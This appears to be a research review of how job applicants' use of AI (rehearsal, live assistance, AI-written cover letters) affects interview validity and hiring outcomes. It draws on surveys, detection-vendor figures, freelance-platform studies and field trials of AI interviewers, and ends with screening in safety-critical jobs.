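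People presented themselves differently to AI because they thought it gives more weight to analysis than to feelings or intuition. When researchers asked them to think of reasons why their expectations of the AI might be wrong, they presented themselves much as they would to a person. In another study, people were told that AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision. Their self-presentation was about halfway between that of people assessed only by AI and people assessed only by a human.

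One study also included people who were not being assessed, whose answers give a rough baseline for how participants normally see themselves. On average, they rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected AI. Both groups that expected an assessor rated themselves above the baseline, but the difference was more than twice as large for those who expected AI.

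Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer selected only people who scored above 6 on this scale, 27% of participants would be selected with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure probably overstates the effect of the AI. People's answers to the same questions vary from week to week, so some of the 27% would have crossed the threshold anyway.

The effect was smaller when something was at stake. In one study, 1,789 people competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well they described them. A randomly chosen person who expected an algorithm to assess them would have ranked the analytical attributes higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time. Among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job on the platform Upwork, those who expected AI to assess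 them described themselves as more analytical by 0.25 standard deviations, but the two groups may not have been comparable.

People who expected to be assessed by AI also emphasized their creativity and social and ethical considerations less. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026) warn in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article for managers, that candidates mute their empathy and present themselves in more similar ways. They see this as a threat to validity.

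The threat to validity is plausible, but these studies measured how people described themselves and did not test how well those descriptions predicted their work. If half the applicants shifted their interview scores by 0.44 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to merit, validity would hardly fall. It could fall much more in an interview meant to identify kind people if kind applicants chose to talk about their analytical work instead.

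Other studies have conflicting findings on whether AI judges make candidates less honest. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), Suen and Hung tested several interview interfaces on real applicants and found that the design could increase or decrease both honest and deceptive impression management. In their later field study, candidates reported less extensive faking when software helped with the assessment. By contrast, *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) reports that people's intention to fake rose when AI did the interviewing. That effect depended partly on how good people thought AI was at detecting faking, and it changed when a senior executive issued a warning.

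Candidates' beliefs about the software probably explain much of the disagreement. People who think it can detect lies have a reason to be honest, while people who have no idea how it scores them may try everything. Lakhiwal told Melancon that applicants seemed to be "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". If so, telling candidates how the scoring works is an easy improvement. But candidates could also paste that explanation into a chatbot to help them practise, and none of these experiments tested what happens then.

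### Practice with a chatbot

Research on AI rehearsal mostly describes the practice tools and what users think of them. In *Virtual Interviewers, Real Results* (2025), people who tried mock technical interviews with an AI found it realistic. It gave them hints, explained concepts and asked them to run test cases, as a human interviewer might. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice platform with 101 accounts and 1,564 interview sessions, about 15 per account. The Atlanta candidates had a single coaching session. If these figures reflect ordinary users, some people are practising a great deal, but the session counts do not show whether they got better at real interviews.

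*Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations*, a study from September 2026, measured university students' facial and vocal expressions before and after they practised with a chatbot. Software detected more joy in their faces and more happiness in their voices afterwards. On both measures, the average change was about half the spread of individual changes. The researchers warn that these changes are not direct evidence of interview success. The students may also have looked happier the second time simply because they knew what to expect.

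Skousen, Steffen and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Video Interviews and Artificial Intelligence*, tested AI feedback on a large online interview service and found no support for the idea that it improved interview performance. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

There appears to be no published randomised trial in which some people practised with a language model, others did not, and independent raters then scored interviews that everyone took alone. This gap is surprising because the experiment would not be difficult, and Tross and Maurer ran a similar one with human coaching almost two decades ago. Until someone runs such a trial, nobody will know how large the average gain from AI rehearsal is, or whether weak candidates gain more than strong ones.

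Researchers in neighbouring fields have started running randomised trials of practice with language models. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) tested simulated patients and AI feedback on more than 90 novice counsellors, but did not include a comparison group without AI. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a virtual patient for teaching clinicians to talk about serious illness, including end-of-life care.

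Even very good results from such trials would not settle the question for interviews. A counsellor who practises counselling is practising her job, so a higher score probably means she has become better at it, whereas an applicant who practises interviews may get better at interviews without getting better at the job.

*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) is a study of AI interviewers based on Reddit posts and research interviews. In it, 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees described deliberately putting keywords in their answers. Some people memorised prewritten answers to common questions. One Reddit user thought that honesty mattered less than using the right phrases.

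No experiment seems to have measured whether different candidates' interview answers become more alike after AI rehearsal. The Georgia team calculated similarity only between the two answers that each candidate gave.

### From the interview into the job

There also seems to be no study that tracked the job performance of candidates who had rehearsed with a language model. The available evidence is anecdotal. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), a survey that covered hiring practices, one respondent described candidates who used AI "to be very prepared for the interview" but whose skills fell short once they were hired. This is what one would fear from AI rehearsal, but employers also made disappointing hires before chatbots existed, and they have no reason to complain about well-prepared candidates who turned out well.

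In a field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group, and followed them afterwards. Both recruiters and AI assessed the interviews, and the AI's scores predicted later employment better than the recruiters' did. This is useful evidence about who should score interviews, but the experiment did not test coaching. Later employment also doesn't show how well someone does the job, since a polished talker may impress both the AI scorer and the next employer.

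The closest evidence on preparation and validity comes from a study without AI. *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience* (Orji, 2025) varied whether people had time to prepare before recording an answer, and whether the question's wording prompted them to describe their best performance. The wording raised interview scores and led people to tell more stories. Preparation time did not raise scores, but both preparation time and wording affected how closely scores were related to contextual job performance. Although a minute or so of thinking is very different from two weeks with a chatbot, these results are a good reason not to judge AI rehearsal by average scores alone, because preparation can change what a score predicts without changing the average.

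The Georgia researchers had some of the data needed to test whether candidates who embellish do worse work. They invited the 100 candidates with the best interview ratings to design the flyer, and they knew how much deception each had admitted to. They used the flyer job to make the experiment realistic and did not report on the flyers themselves. Asking a few designers to grade the flyers, without knowing who made them, would be a cheap way to find out.

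## Surveys and platform records of AI use by applicants

Researchers assign chatbots to participants in experiments, but applicants in real hiring choose whether to use one, and the damage to an employer's ranking of applicants depends partly on how many do. Published figures range from under 3% to 92%, mostly because they measure different things. Some are the share of applicants who used AI on a CV, some are the share of employers who suspected an applicant of using it, and some are the share of interviews that a company's own software flagged as suspicious.

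### What applicants admit

The best evidence on live help comes from real job applicants. In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (*International Journal of Selection and Assessment*), Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked applicants whether they had used AI on a standard test (not an interview) with cognitive and non-cognitive parts.

Of the 5,675 people in the first group, who applied in the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% reported using generative AI alone, and up to 19% reported using it with tools such as search engines. The larger figure is hard to interpret because it could include both people who mostly searched the web and people who pasted every question into a chatbot. Reported use was higher in a second group of 3,356 a year later.

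The researchers also tested three warnings, which they called consequences, educational and reasoning. In 2024, all three lowered reported AI use compared with no warning, and there was limited evidence that the consequences warning worked best. In 2025, they used only the consequences warning, which again lowered reported use. It did not change why or where applicants used AI, how well they thought AI worked, or how they felt about the assessment.

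Fewer applicants may have used AI after a warning, or fewer may have admitted it, since someone who has just read about the consequences has an extra reason to answer "no". HR Tech Edge reported a similar result from the testing company Talogy, based on more than 2,000 test takers. When Talogy asked people to confirm beforehand that they would not use AI, search engines or other help, the share who admitted to outside help fell from 28% to 13%, but admitting it then also meant admitting to a broken promise.

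AI use was not systematically related to applicants' job-fit scores, although people who used it because of stress scored slightly lower. This is mildly reassuring, but if weaker applicants were more likely to use AI, it may have raised their scores to the average. Job-fit scores also don't measure later performance, so they can't show whether AI use made the interviews worse at predicting it.

Self-reports almost certainly understate use, because applicants who admit to it may lose the job. In a British poll for the recruitment company PeopleScout, only 38% of people who had used generative AI in a job search were willing to tell employers. If the 2024 applicants, fewer than 3% of whom reported use, were equally willing to admit it, the true figure could be nearly 8%. Gdoc.io's survey of 500 American job seekers, *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026), found that only about one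 in eight always disclosed AI use. At that rate, the true figure could be as high as 24%. Both estimates are rough, because the questions covered every use of AI, including help with CVs, and people may be more open with researchers than with employers.

Anonymous surveys make people less afraid to admit using AI. Blind, an app where employees discuss work anonymously, surveyed 3,617 verified professionals in the United States, and 20% said they had secretly used AI during job interviews, according to HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*. HCAMag's *1 in 5 employees admit to using AI in job interviews* reports that 55% of the same group agreed that this had become the norm.

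Blind's users, many of whom work for technology companies, are not typical job applicants. The 20% is a share of people rather than interviews. If each of those people had used AI in one interview out of ten, only 2% of the group's interviews would have involved it. Blind runs an app and has no detection software to promote, but it does benefit from the publicity that a startling poll brings.

PeopleScout's poll gives much lower figures for a broader group. YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in the UK who had changed jobs in the previous year, and PeopleScout's *The Truth About Gen AI & Job Seekers* reports that 18% had used generative AI at some point in their search. Of the users who had a live virtual interview, 8% used AI to help with it. PeopleScout's *The Truth About AI in Job Applications* (2026) reports that 4% of this group used it during the interview, which is at most seven people, or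 less than 1% of those surveyed. A fifth of the AI users, or 3.6% of everyone surveyed, had used it to complete an online test.

The low figures are more believable because PeopleScout sells an audit of employers' exposure to AI and would have gained more from an alarming result. But the poll left out everyone who was still looking for work.

Other surveys give figures in between. Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises employers, reported that 39% of 3,290 candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI when applying. Of those, 29% had used it to generate answers to assessment questions, or about 11% of all candidates. In a 2025 survey by the British careers service Prospects, one in ten students had used AI "to complete online tests or during interviews" (Prospects Luminate). In the Gdoc.io survey, one in ten people said AI fed them prompts during a live interview.

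### What employers suspect

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) is a British body that sells membership and conferences to organisations that recruit students. In its 2026 survey, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed some kind of misconduct in selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. These percentages include employers that had only one unproven suspicion.

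Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) gives a narrower figure from the same survey: 66% of employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview. The year before, 61% had reported undisclosed or unauthorised use, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back*. Almost all employers who interview many people will eventually encounter a case. If every employer interviewed 500 candidates and interviewers noticed AI use in only one candidate out of 460, two thirds of employers would still have a case to report.

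Interviewers also suspect cheating much more often than they catch it. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, published a survey of 63 interviewers, most of them at the largest technology companies. At the large companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of cheating with AI, but only 31% had caught one. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*).

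### What detection software flags

The most quoted platform figure comes from Fabric, whose software conducts first-round interviews and looks for signs of cheating. In *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026*, Fabric co-founder Vijayvergiya (2026) analysed 19,368 interviews held on the company's platform between July 2025 and January 2026. The software flagged 38.5% of all candidates, 48% of those applying for technical roles and 12% of those applying for sales roles. Vijayvergiya calls all the flagged candidates cheaters and concludes that cheating is "the new normal".

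Fabric's software flags a candidate when it estimates the probability of cheating at above 40%. Even if those estimates were accurate, a candidate at 41% would more likely be innocent than guilty. The software's signals include response times and language patterns, but an honest candidate can also pause and then speak fluently. Michael Kuczynski, who founded a rival detection company, told HR Reporter that a brilliant engineer on his team stares into space for 30 seconds before giving an answer that sounds like a PhD thesis.

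The true rate of cheating depends on how often the software flags honest people. Vijayvergiya writes that Fabric detects 85% of cheating. If that is right, the same 38.5% could mean any of the following:

| Honest candidates wrongly flagged | Candidates who really had help |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 38.5% | None |

Fabric has not said which row is right. In *AI Interview Cheating Detection* (2026), the company writes that a flag is "not a verdict" and that no vendor publishes false-positive rates, because the makers of cheating tools would design against them. That may be so, but without a false-positive rate, nobody can convert the 38.5% flag rate into a rate of cheating.

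Vijayvergiya also reports that 61% of flagged candidates scored high enough to pass, which he takes as evidence that cheating works. But he advises employers to be suspicious of perfect answers given without hesitation, and if the software does the same, it will flag good candidates for answering well. He attributes a tripling of the flag rate between July and September 2025 to better cheating tools and viral videos, but a change in the detector or in Fabric's customers could also have caused it. Flanagan (2026), in *Fabric's Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells*, treats the figures as a vendor's account and blames the interview format, in which no person is present to ask a follow-up question.

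Other sellers also report high rates. CodeSignal, which sells skills tests, flagged 16% of its proctored assessments in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). Kuczynski's company, InterviewGuard, installs software on candidates' computers with their consent, which should provide better evidence than watching their eyes. He told HR Reporter that 40 to 45% of candidates still try to use AI tools after learning that the software is running. This is an oral estimate from someone who sells the software, and it comes from employers who were worried enough to buy it.

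### Comparing applicants before and after ChatGPT

An AI detector is much more useful when researchers also run it on material from before chatbots existed. Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) did this in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, with 6,000 essays from one American medical school. Half came from the 2021–22 admissions cycle, before ChatGPT, and half from 2023–24. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text without AI.

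Among the main personal essays, 2.7% were rated less than 50% likely to be human-written in the earlier cycle, and 12.3% in the later one. The earlier figure is probably almost all false alarms. Subtracting it leaves 9.6 percentage points, so the researchers estimate that applicants wrote about 10% of essays in the later cycle with AI help. The application service's rules at the time prohibited AI-written essays, and every applicant had certified that they followed those rules.

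The true figure could be higher. Spies and colleagues cite a small study in which GPTZero detected only 65% of AI-written texts. At that rate, about 15% of the essays would have involved AI, and lightly edited AI text may be even harder to detect. The program also gave lower probabilities of human authorship to essays by applicants who needed a visa. These applicants may have used AI more, or the program may have misclassified the plainer English of second-language writers as AI-written. The researchers advise schools not to use such detectors on individual applicants.

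Essays that looked more like AI writing were no more or less likely to lead to an interview or a place, though the estimates were imprecise. The figures are for writing at home nearly three years ago, so they are weak evidence about interviews now. The method would also work for interviews. Fabric could run its detector on candidates who answered under supervision, with no access to AI, and count how many it wrongly flags.

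In *Do Cheaters Prosper?*, a white paper from the testing company HireVue, Papa and Cornell write that average scores on the company's AI-scored interview questions remained "incredibly stable" after ChatGPT arrived. They infer that most candidates weren't using it to cheat, but they give no figures for the scores.

HireVue's own experiment undermines the inference. Its staff put interview questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and most answers scored about 3 out of 5, the same as the average candidate's. If many candidates had read out such answers, the average could have stayed the same because weak candidates' scores would have risen while strong candidates' scores fell. The spread of scores would have narrowed, as in Salgado's model, so HireVue should have checked the standard deviation as well.

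The white paper also reports a search for shared scripts. In early 2024, fewer than 1% of 1,000 answers closely matched another candidate's. This is decent evidence that few candidates recited the same text, but the search would have missed answers that a chatbot tailored to each candidate.

### How many people rehearse

Surveys tend to omit AI rehearsal or to group it with other uses. Papa and Cornell show how easily rehearsal blurs into other uses by moving in small steps from practising with a career coach, to having notes and a browser tab open, to looking up answers during the interview.

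The clearest figures on preparation are for American students. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), whose members are university careers offices and recruiters, surveyed 1,479 students who were about to graduate in 2025. In NACE's *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search*, 33% had used AI in their job search, and 63.8% of those, or about 21% of all the students, had used it to prepare for interviews. By spring 2026 the share using AI in the job search had risen to 46%, according to NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026). If the same proportion of those users prepared for interviews with AI, they would make up about 29% of all students.

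Monster's *2026 Graduate AI Readiness Report* (2026) gives a similar figure of 31% for graduates using AI to prepare for interviews. But the job site's note on its methods describes a survey of employed workers about what puts them off an employer, and only 17% of respondents belonged to the youngest generation. Either the note or the report's description of its sample is wrong, so the report adds little support to NACE's figure.

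Few British job changers used AI for live interviews. Even if everyone in PeopleScout's poll had sat a live virtual interview, the 8% of AI users who had AI help with one would be only 1.4% of all respondents, and about half of those had used AI during the interview. Age probably explains part of the gap with the American students. "Preparing" could also mean anything from asking one question about the company to doing two weeks of mock interviews, and the surveys did not measure how many hours applicants spent.

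### What this uptake does to a ranking

Excluding the detector flags and the employers' suspicions, the data support roughly these ranges:

| Kind of use | Share of applicants | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for interviews with AI | 1% of British job changers; 20–30% of American students near graduation | PeopleScout, NACE |
| AI help with online tests | 3–11% | Robie and colleagues, PeopleScout, Gartner |
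| Live AI assistance in interviews | 1–10%; 20% of Blind's users at least once | PeopleScout, Gdoc.io, Blind |
| AI-written text in applications | 10–20% | Spies and colleagues, PeopleScout, Gartner |

Most of these figures rely on people admitting that they used AI, and many date from 2024 or 2025, so the true shares are probably higher now. Only the figures for medical essays are specific to a safety-critical occupation. A police force that recruits mainly new graduates should expect its applicants to rehearse with AI at a rate closer to the American students' than to the job changers'.

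Under the formula for partial uptake, random gains reduce validity most when half the candidates have them, and the reduction at 30% uptake is already close to that maximum. If rehearsal added one standard deviation, validity at 30% uptake would be .38 instead of .42, and a rehearsed candidate would have a 23% chance of reaching the top tenth, against 4% for an unrehearsed one. With a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, the chances would be 13% and 9%. Validity would not rise above its level at 30% uptake until more than 70% of candidates rehearsed.

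Live assistance can do as much harm with far fewer users if it adds more to each score. Suppose 5% of candidates use it and gain two standard deviations. That gain is assumed, but it is not unreasonable for a weak candidate reading out a strong model's answers. Validity again falls to about .38, and these candidates take roughly a third of the places in the top tenth.

Some of the people who lose those places are ones an employer might particularly want. Among the students in the 2025 NACE survey who avoided AI in their job search, 28.9% had ethical concerns about using it, and 15.9% worried that an employer would find out. Some of them presumably avoided AI even where the employer allowed it.

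## Hiring-market data: what happened when written applications became cheap

Surveys can suggest how many applicants use AI, but not how that use changes employers' choices. The best data on this come from cover letters, because online platforms store the text of every letter, the time the applicant spent on it and the employer's response. Most interviews leave little record beyond a score, and no employer knows what a candidate practised at home. One platform also gave some of its workers an AI writing tool on a known date, so economists could compare employers' decisions before and after its introduction.

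### A letter at one click

On Freelancer.com, employers post short remote jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal that works like a cover letter. Employers have to choose quickly. The economist Anaïs Galdin says in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

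On 19 April 2023 the platform released a tool that writes a whole cover letter from the job post. Freelancers with a membership costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers could not see who had. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

The tailoring score compares the words in each letter with those in the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. When one employer wanted a sideways-scrolling section on a WordPress site, an AI-written letter scored 0.54, largely because it repeated the request. The average before the release was about 0.11. The measure is crude, but it did predict hiring at that time. Among applicants for the same job, with price and reputation held constant, a letter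 one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% better chance of winning the work.

Nearly two thirds of the freelancers with access tried the tool, and it wrote about 17% of all letters. Using it made letters more closely tailored to the job, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Most users barely edited the letters it produced, and more than three quarters of the AI-written letters were sent within a minute.

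Access to the tool helped poor letter-writers most. Freelancers who had been one standard deviation above average at tailoring gained less than half as much as the average freelancer. This narrowed the gap between good and poor writers, but tailoring varied more across the letters as a whole, with a standard deviation of 0.135 before the release and 0.164 over the whole period. Part of that increase comes from the rise in average tailoring, and part presumably comes from combining letters written with and without the tool.

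### Employers stopped trusting the letters

A callback on Freelancer.com means the employer opens a private chat with the applicant. Before the release, better-tailored letters got more callbacks. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52% overall, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

| Letters | Extra chance of a callback for one standard deviation more tailoring | Change |
|---|---|---|
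| Before the release | 0.51 percentage points | – |
| After the release, written without the tool | 0.32 | −36% |
| After the release, written with the tool | 0.15 | −70% |

The tool's direct effect on the letters seems too small to explain a fall of half. If 17% of letters gain 1.3 standard deviations of tailoring for reasons unrelated to merit, the variance of tailoring rises by about 24%, and tailoring should then be about a fifth less informative to employers. Cui and colleagues think employers also began to discount tailoring in every letter because they could not tell which letters freelancers had written themselves. Employers who had previously hired on the platform cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for newcomers, who had never seen letters from before the tool.

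If this is right, freelancers who never used the tool still lost much of the benefit of writing a careful letter. But some letters in the "without the tool" row may also be AI-written, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and the platform cannot track what users paste in from elsewhere. This part of the study also only compares results before and after, with no control group of employers unaffected by AI.

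Employers turned to applicants' reputations instead, and the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22%. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project did not visibly change. The shift is unlikely to hurt established freelancers, but those with no reviews have lost one of their few ways to stand out.

A callback is the employer's decision, so it can't show whether the applicant would have done good work. The 52% fall measures how much less employers relied on letters. Measuring a fall in the letters' validity would require data on how the work turned out.

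### When effort stopped showing

Galdin and Silbert did look at whether freelancers finished the job. They used 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on the same platform, from January 2021 to July 2024. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and her application, excluding times under four seconds or over 12 minutes. The typical applicant took 42 seconds before ChatGPT and 26 seconds in 2024.

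To measure the quality of the signal, a language model graded each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five of these were specific to the job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how hard the task was. A proposal almost identical to another by the same freelancer got zero on all five. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

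Before language models, freelancers who spent longer on their proposals sent better ones, and those who sent better proposals were more likely to complete the job. Employers also favored better proposals. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower.

Among proposals written with the platform's tool, however, more time spent was associated with a worse signal. The tool's unedited draft may already have fit the job post so closely that editing could only reduce the fit. After ChatGPT's release, the quality of a proposal also no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Of the findings in the letter studies, this comes closest to a loss of criterion-related validity, although it covers only applicants who were hired.

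Editing may still have helped freelancers get offers. Cui and colleagues compared AI-assisted letters by the same freelancer and found that about three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Employers may have noticed the human editing, or freelancers may have edited more when a job suited them.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market, based on Spence's idea that able people can produce a good signal more easily. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, so they lost work once employers could compare little besides price.

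These figures are close to a worst case, because the model removes the signal completely, while the link with callbacks in Cui and colleagues' data fell by about half. The economists also inferred ability from effort and bids, not from grades for finished work. Employers in the simulation lost little, because a 5% fall in wages made up for the weaker hires. A public service with a fixed pay scale would get the weaker hires without the lower wages.

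The two studies differ somewhat on how well reputation can replace a letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. If so, the employers who switched to reputation should have made worse choices, yet completion rates held steady. Completion is a weak measure of quality for a small coding job, though, because a mediocre freelancer may finish as often as a good one.

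Other research suggests that AI weakens written signals, but not in every case. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but that this did not bring more interview invitations because the models mainly improved standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to generative AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes.

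### What carries over to interviews

Live AI assistance resembles the Freelancer.com tool because it produces what the employer judges. But rehearsing with AI still takes effort, about 14 hours for two weeks of evening practice, compared with 26 seconds for a typical proposal in 2024. People who work harder at rehearsing will therefore probably still give better answers, and the reversal that Galdin and Silbert found is unlikely.

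The interview's format matters too. A live panel can interrupt, ask for a detail or change direction, which doesn't happen in a recorded interview with set questions. One widely used platform asks technology applicants five questions, including one about a time when they set goals that were hard to reach, and allows up to two minutes for each answer. That is at most ten minutes of speech, or about 1,400 words. A candidate who knew the questions in advance could memorize answers written entirely by a chatbot, which would make the interview close to a spoken cover letter.

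Interviewers may also find it harder to adjust than the freelance employers did. Those employers could pay less attention to a polished letter. In a structured interview, the interviewer gives marks for any answer that meets the criteria on the scoring scale, however the candidate came by it. This protects honest candidates from blanket suspicion, but inflated scores stand until the organisation changes the questions, the scale or the weight of the interview.

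### Interviews still improve on CVs

Field experiments on real applicants since 2024 suggest that adding an interview to a hiring process still helps employers choose, at least for some jobs, so applicants' use of AI has apparently not made those interviews uninformative. Chatbots were freely available during all of the experiments, so some candidates had presumably rehearsed with one. None compared candidates who had rehearsed this way with candidates who hadn't, so they cannot show how much better the interviews might have worked without AI.

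*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates each skill. (Two of the paper's four authors work with micro1.) In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview and sent the others through the usual CV screening. Recruiters then picked 35 finalists from each group for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group each finalist came from.

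Of the finalists from the AI-interview route, 54% (19 people) passed, compared with 34% (12 people) from the usual route. If the two routes were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The smaller experiment is more convincing. All 1,108 of its candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the results. Of the finalists those recruiters chose, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs alone. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

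The AI interview seems to have helped partly by exposing empty claims. About 21% of those who completed it in the larger experiment had listed at least one required skill on their CV but could not answer any question about it correctly. An independent developer checked 180 of the software's skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them. Candidates would struggle to prepare for questions like these without learning the skill, and those who learn it deserve the higher score. Live help, however, could let candidates answer correctly without having the skill. micro1 gives each candidate an automated proctoring score, but the experiments did not test how well it detects cheating.

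Passing a second interview is a poor proxy for job performance, because the same rehearsal can help with both interviews. Suppose scores on two interviews correlate .50 with each other and .42 with job performance when nobody rehearses. If half the candidates then rehearse and gain one standard deviation on each interview, regardless of merit, the correlation between the interviews rises to .60, while each interview's correlation with job performance falls to .376. The first interview would predict the second better, even though both would predict job performance less well. Aka and colleagues had no data on performance after hiring.

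### Voice interviewers in call-centre hiring

A larger trial tracked people after they were hired. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and reasoning.

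| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

Offers therefore rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The last row shows that people who started work after an AI interview were no more likely to stay than the others, so retention rose because more people started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, more than a quarter of whom never started.

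Even so, the company hired more people without any visible loss of quality. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of new hires did not decline. The AI interviewer covered more topics on average (6.8 against 5.5), which may have given recruiters more information. But recruiters also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test after AI interviews, so the test may partly explain the result.

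The trial compared two interviewers, and applicants in both groups had the same access to chatbots. Much of the interview also covered matters that offered little scope for coaching, such as where applicants lived and which shifts they could work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that the trial involved a single provider, labour market and type of job. Staying a month in a call centre is a real outcome, but it is little evidence of whether an interview can identify people who stay calm in an emergency.

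### Recorded answers and later careers

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that used the recorded interview with five set questions. It began in April 2024 with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. When the researchers only asked applicants to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, compared with 40% of those invited to a recorded one. Applicants with degrees dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, so the employer lost good candidates along with weak ones.

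The scoring software read only a transcript of each answer, which makes these interviews even closer to a written application. Yet its scores predicted applicants' careers over the next 12 months, generally at least twice as well as professional recruiters' scores or CV ratings. So in 2024, recorded answers to standard questions still contained useful information, much of which recruiters missed.

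Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to check whether people had found a new job or role, moved out of unemployment or held a senior position. The scores may not predict the quality of people's work as well as they predict these outcomes.

The recruiters' mistakes also give candidates a reason to focus on rehearsing their first answer. Recruiters tended to give later answers marks similar to the first, while the software judged each answer more independently. A candidate who perfects her first answer may therefore raise her marks for the other four without preparing them.

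## Safety-critical occupations: what the interview adds and what a failure costs

Finding a new job within a year is a reasonable sign that a technology applicant was worth hiring, but a much weaker sign that a pilot was. Employers in safety-critical occupations want to choose the best candidates, but they also have to keep out dangerous ones. Coaching affects these two aims differently, so an interview can get worse at keeping out dangerous candidates even if its validity does not change.

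### Ranking and screening

Suppose a police force uses an interview with a validity of .42 and passes the half of candidates who score above average. The bottom 5% on later performance, here called "unsafe", perform on average about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so their interview scores should average 0.87 standard deviations (.42 × 2.06) below the pass mark. Individual scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.91, so about 17% of the unsafe candidates pass.

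Now suppose everyone rehearses with a chatbot and gains half a standard deviation. Their ranking doesn't change, so validity is still .42. But the unsafe candidates now average only 0.37 standard deviations below the pass mark, and about 35% of them pass. Out of 10,000 applicants, 500 of them unsafe, the force would pass about 173 unsafe people instead of 87.

The obvious remedy is to raise the pass mark by half a standard deviation too. The table shows when that works.

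| Who gains from rehearsal | Pass mark | Unsafe candidates who pass | All candidates who pass | Unsafe people among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Original | 17% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Everyone gains 0.5 | Original | 35% | 69% | 2.5% |
| Everyone gains 0.5 | Raised by 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 1.7% |
| A random half gain 1, the rest nothing | Raised by 0.5 | 21% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe candidates gain 1, the rest slightly under 0.5 | Raised by 0.5 | 35% | 50% | 3.5% |

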